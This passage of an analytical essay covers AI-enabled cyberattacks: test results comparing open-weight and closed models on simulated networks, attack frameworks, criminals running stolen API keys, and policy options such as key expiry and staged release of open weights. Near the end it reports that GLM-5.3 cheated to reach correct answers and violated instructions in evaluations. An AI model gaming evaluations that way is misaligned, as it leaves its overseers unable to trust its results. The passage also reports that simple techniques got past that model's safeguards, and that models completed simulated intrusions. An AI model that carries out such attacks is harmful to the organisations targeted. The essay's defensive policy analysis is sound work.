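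The most recent result, from December 8, is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger security. On one network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026). That difference is too small to rank them. Neither could complete Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network. A week earlier, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved it in every completed run.

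| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, Epoch AI's cyber index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | The best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 months |
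| AISI, three harder networks, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026, weights in November) | Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4 months to release, 5 to the weights |

The gap has therefore changed little since July, while open-weight models have become much better at attacks. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects them to match today's best closed models in 2027.

The gap in months also overstates the US models' lead for most criminals, because the government testers switched off those models' safeguards in the July comparison with Kimi K3 and in the Zero Energy test. An ordinary customer can't do that. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks, and it may already be the strongest model that will carry out a whole attack for someone without verified access. But the simulated networks had no human defenders, and AISI cautions that success on them doesn't show that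 a model could break into a well-defended company.

### Public frameworks that join models to tools

Public frameworks such as the open-source PentAGI connect a model to security tools. The user generally names a target and a goal, and the model plans the work. The framework runs the tools in an isolated environment, returns their results to the model and keeps a record for the next step. The model can usually be swapped, so the same framework can work with a commercial service or a model on the user's own server.

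Penetration testers use this kind of software to get through routine checks faster. A company's security staff can use it to test their own network between visits from an outside firm, students can practise on deliberately vulnerable machines, and researchers can compare models under the same conditions. Like intruders, they all want the software to find flaws and prove that those flaws are real.

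Anthropic found that public frameworks reproduce much of the structure that GTG-1002 had to build in 2025. Klein had called building that structure the hardest part of the campaign, and attackers can now download much of it. GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies, ran an open-source testing platform against live websites, and the platform's agents tried several kinds of attack without supervision.

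Attackers also build private tools for narrower jobs. GTG-10007's operators used a tool server to connect Claude to a decompiler, a type of program that many security researchers use every day to turn finished software back into something close to readable code. With one workflow, the operators found more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment in a month.

### Three weeks on a stolen key

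The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-50014, stole AI keys during several break-ins and used one key for roughly three weeks. With it they broke into a French retail chain, probed an online identity service and continued their attack on a nonprofit. One affiliate also used the key to develop a shop for stolen payment cards. The attackers took the keys from the systems of Anthropic's customers and did not breach Anthropic itself.

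A stolen key gives an attacker free computing power and makes the attack look like the owner's activity. The French-speaking activist's software switched among stolen keys and mixed its requests with the owners' ordinary traffic. Stolen keys can also be resold. Anthropic describes brokers who buy keys and login sessions, and resellers who use each one until its allowance runs out.

Identity checks don't stop an attacker with a stolen key, because the provider has correctly identified the key's owner. Monitoring can still help, since a retailer's customer service bot doesn't need to scan other companies. Closing the whole account would also shut down the retailer's bot, so a provider can usually do less damage by cancelling one key and calling the customer, who will know whether the activity is theirs.

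The abuse would have lasted at most a week if the key had expired after seven days, as some keys in Anthropic's verified-access programme must. Credentials that last an hour would be better still. Expiry works best against a thief who copied a key once, for instance from public code, and less well against one who still has access to the computer that receives the replacement. Anthropic found malware that kept collecting new login sessions from infected devices after the owners had reset the old ones.

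Hardware-bound login requires a physical key or a secret that can't leave the user's device. It stops a thief from signing in with a stolen password and creating new API keys, but it doesn't protect an ordinary API key that has already leaked, because anyone who has the key can use it. To prevent that, the provider would have to require proof from the customer's hardware with each request.

Address restrictions may be the most effective of the three against a copied key. If the provider accepts requests only from the company's own servers, the thief has to send the attack through the company's network, where the company has a chance to notice it. The list of allowed addresses needs maintenance, since cloud servers change addresses and staff work from home. The restriction also can't protect a key inside a phone app, because legitimate requests come from phones everywhere. One ShinyHunters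 affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for secrets that developers had left inside. Developers should keep such keys on a server and have the app contact that server instead.

### What blocking achieves if attackers can switch

Critics of strict safeguards, such as Bianco, argue that a blocked attacker will use another model. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that privately run agents could transform many parts of criminals' business at once, from break-ins to supporting work.

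Blocking attackers from a model would mostly inconvenience honest users if the attackers could easily switch to one that is just as good. Whether an equally good replacement exists depends on which model the provider blocks. An attacker who can't use GPT-6 Astra loses a model that can solve Zero Energy, which no open-weight model is known to do. Losing access to Opus 4.6 matters much less, because GLM-5.2 matched it on AISI's short tasks in June. This is a good argument for strict limits on the newest models and looser ones on work that downloadable models already do well. Anthropic's rule that Fable 5 may find flaws that other widely available models can also find follows the same logic.

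Switching models also takes time. Doing so in the middle of an investigation delayed even Hugging Face's staff, who host open-weight models for a living. An attacker who loses access halfway through a break-in faces the same delay, during which the victim may notice the intrusion. But the delay happens only once, because the attacker can start the next operation with a private model. A framework that accepts any model makes the change easier.

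Raising attackers' costs is a weak justification for blocking them. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. Kimi K3.1 Pro's successful attacks in AISI's December tests cost about $42 each. GTG-50020 sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for the data stolen from one victim, so these model costs would not deter a similar attacker.

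Running a strong model privately requires powerful hardware. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, which would take up 320 gigabytes of memory at one byte each, far more than an ordinary computer has. Most attackers would have to rent a server or break into one. Renting leaves payment and network records that investigators can follow.

Attackers leave more evidence when they use a monitored service. Anthropic could warn GTG-1002's targets because it had the group's requests, which it would not have seen if the group had used a private model. This supports monitoring more than blocking. A provider that blocks attackers early prevents some harm but can no longer observe them, so it should save immediate blocks for requests that would be dangerous to answer even once.

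The best reply to the displacement argument is that restrictions give defenders a head start, although Project Glasswing's was shorter than Anthropic expected. In June, the company predicted that other developers would need at least six more months to match Mythos. By late September, comparable models had arrived, according to Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

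Publishing a fix can also help attackers. Mozilla publishes the code for Firefox fixes before all users receive the updated browser. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 used such fixes to work out the underlying flaws and built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A defender's head start can therefore make things temporarily worse if it produces thousands of public fixes that users are slow to install. Software companies can reduce this risk by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

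### What would show whether attackers switch

Nobody appears to have published the share of blocked attackers who move to another model. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same attackers before and after a ban. Several kinds of records could help:

- Security companies could check whether a banned group's servers and malware stay active, and whether its attacks slow down.
- Police could record which models a seized attack server was set up to use.
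- Providers could compare identifiers from banned accounts to see how many reappear at a competitor.
- Companies that host open-weight models could count suspected attacks before and after another provider tightens its safeguards.

The evidence is mostly individual cases. Bianco asserts that state-sponsored groups moved to private models after providers banned them, but names no group. The suspected China-linked group installed open-weight models in hacked cloud systems, which shows that some attackers use these models but not that a block caused them to switch. The intruder who broke into more than 600 network devices used at least two commercial services, so switching between providers would have been easy.

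Anthropic can see only misuse of its own models, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), so its data can't settle the question.

The trade in stolen keys is better evidence that open-weight models were not yet a full substitute. Criminals worked hard to get Claude, and GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased version, all unsuccessful. They would have had less reason to do this if a free download had served them equally well. But some thieves may have wanted Claude mainly because a stolen key let them avoid paying for computing. Anthropic's cases also end in August 2026, before most attackers could have adopted GLM-5.3 and before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. The price of stolen keys in 2027 would help show whether the demand has lasted.

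### Restricting open weights

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't recall it, close a user's account or add a better classifier to those copies. Any effective restriction therefore has to be in place before release.

Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company also trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added protections that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Baptista and Chen report that critics say these protections become harder to enforce once people can download and alter the model.

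Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this result, but AISI's experience with the Kimi and DeepSeek models supports the finding. The two-week delay was more useful in principle than the safeguards, because users couldn't undo it. But it was too short for most software companies to use the model to find flaws in their software, fix them and deliver the updates. A delay of several months, during which the makers of widely used software had access to the model, would be a more serious attempt.

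Some people want to go further and keep such models closed. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes one critic, Papadatos, who says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities" and argues that hospitals can't adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change its methods in a week. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, replies that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Both points are reasonable, but Delangue's depends on hospitals having staff who can install and run the system.

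National rules would have limited reach. The strongest open-weight models in the tests above all came from Chinese companies. A US ban on publishing weights wouldn't bind those companies, and a US ban on using open-weight models would affect law-abiding hospitals much more than intruders. The White House's voluntary framework for testing new models reportedly doesn't cover open ones. An agreement between the US and China on testing and staged release would cover more of the important developers, but developers in other countries could still publish their models freely.

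Restrictions would also hurt defenders who depend on open models, as Hugging Face did during its investigation. A bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending a provider its logs, and nobody can withdraw the model during an emergency. Bianco recommends that security teams keep a fallback ready for when their main model refuses. *Open Secure AI Alliance Expands at Black Hat* (Kerravala, 2026) describes an industry group, involving Nvidia and Cisco, that promotes open defensive tools because companies can inspect them. Cisco has released its own open-weight models for finding flaws in code.

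Defenders who use open-weight models still need to confine them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, in some of its evaluations, Irregular observed GLM-5.3 violating instructions. A hospital that runs GLM-5.3 should restrict which systems the model can reach, as it would with a commercial agent.

### Restricting public security tools

A code-hosting site could remove PentAGI and similar frameworks, but people who already have copies could share them elsewhere, and skilled attackers could have a model write a replacement. Honest testers would lose a shared place to report bugs and check whether an update is safe. Removal makes more sense for a tool built only for crime, such as ransomware with a ready-made payment page, than for a framework that many testers use in authorized tests.

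The maintainers of a framework could make it require a list of permitted addresses and block connections to any others. This would protect honest testers if their agent followed a link to a supplier's network, but an attacker could delete the check, just as they can leave out MCP's authorization.

Companies that rent out computing power are better placed to reach deliberate attackers. If a company runs an open-weight model for its customers, it can monitor requests and close accounts much as Anthropic does, even though the model's developer can't. Requiring hosting companies to do this, as OpenAI proposes, would still let defenders download the model and run it themselves. It would miss attackers who own enough hardware or have broken into someone else's, but many criminals have no such hardware and would again depend on a company that can refuse them.
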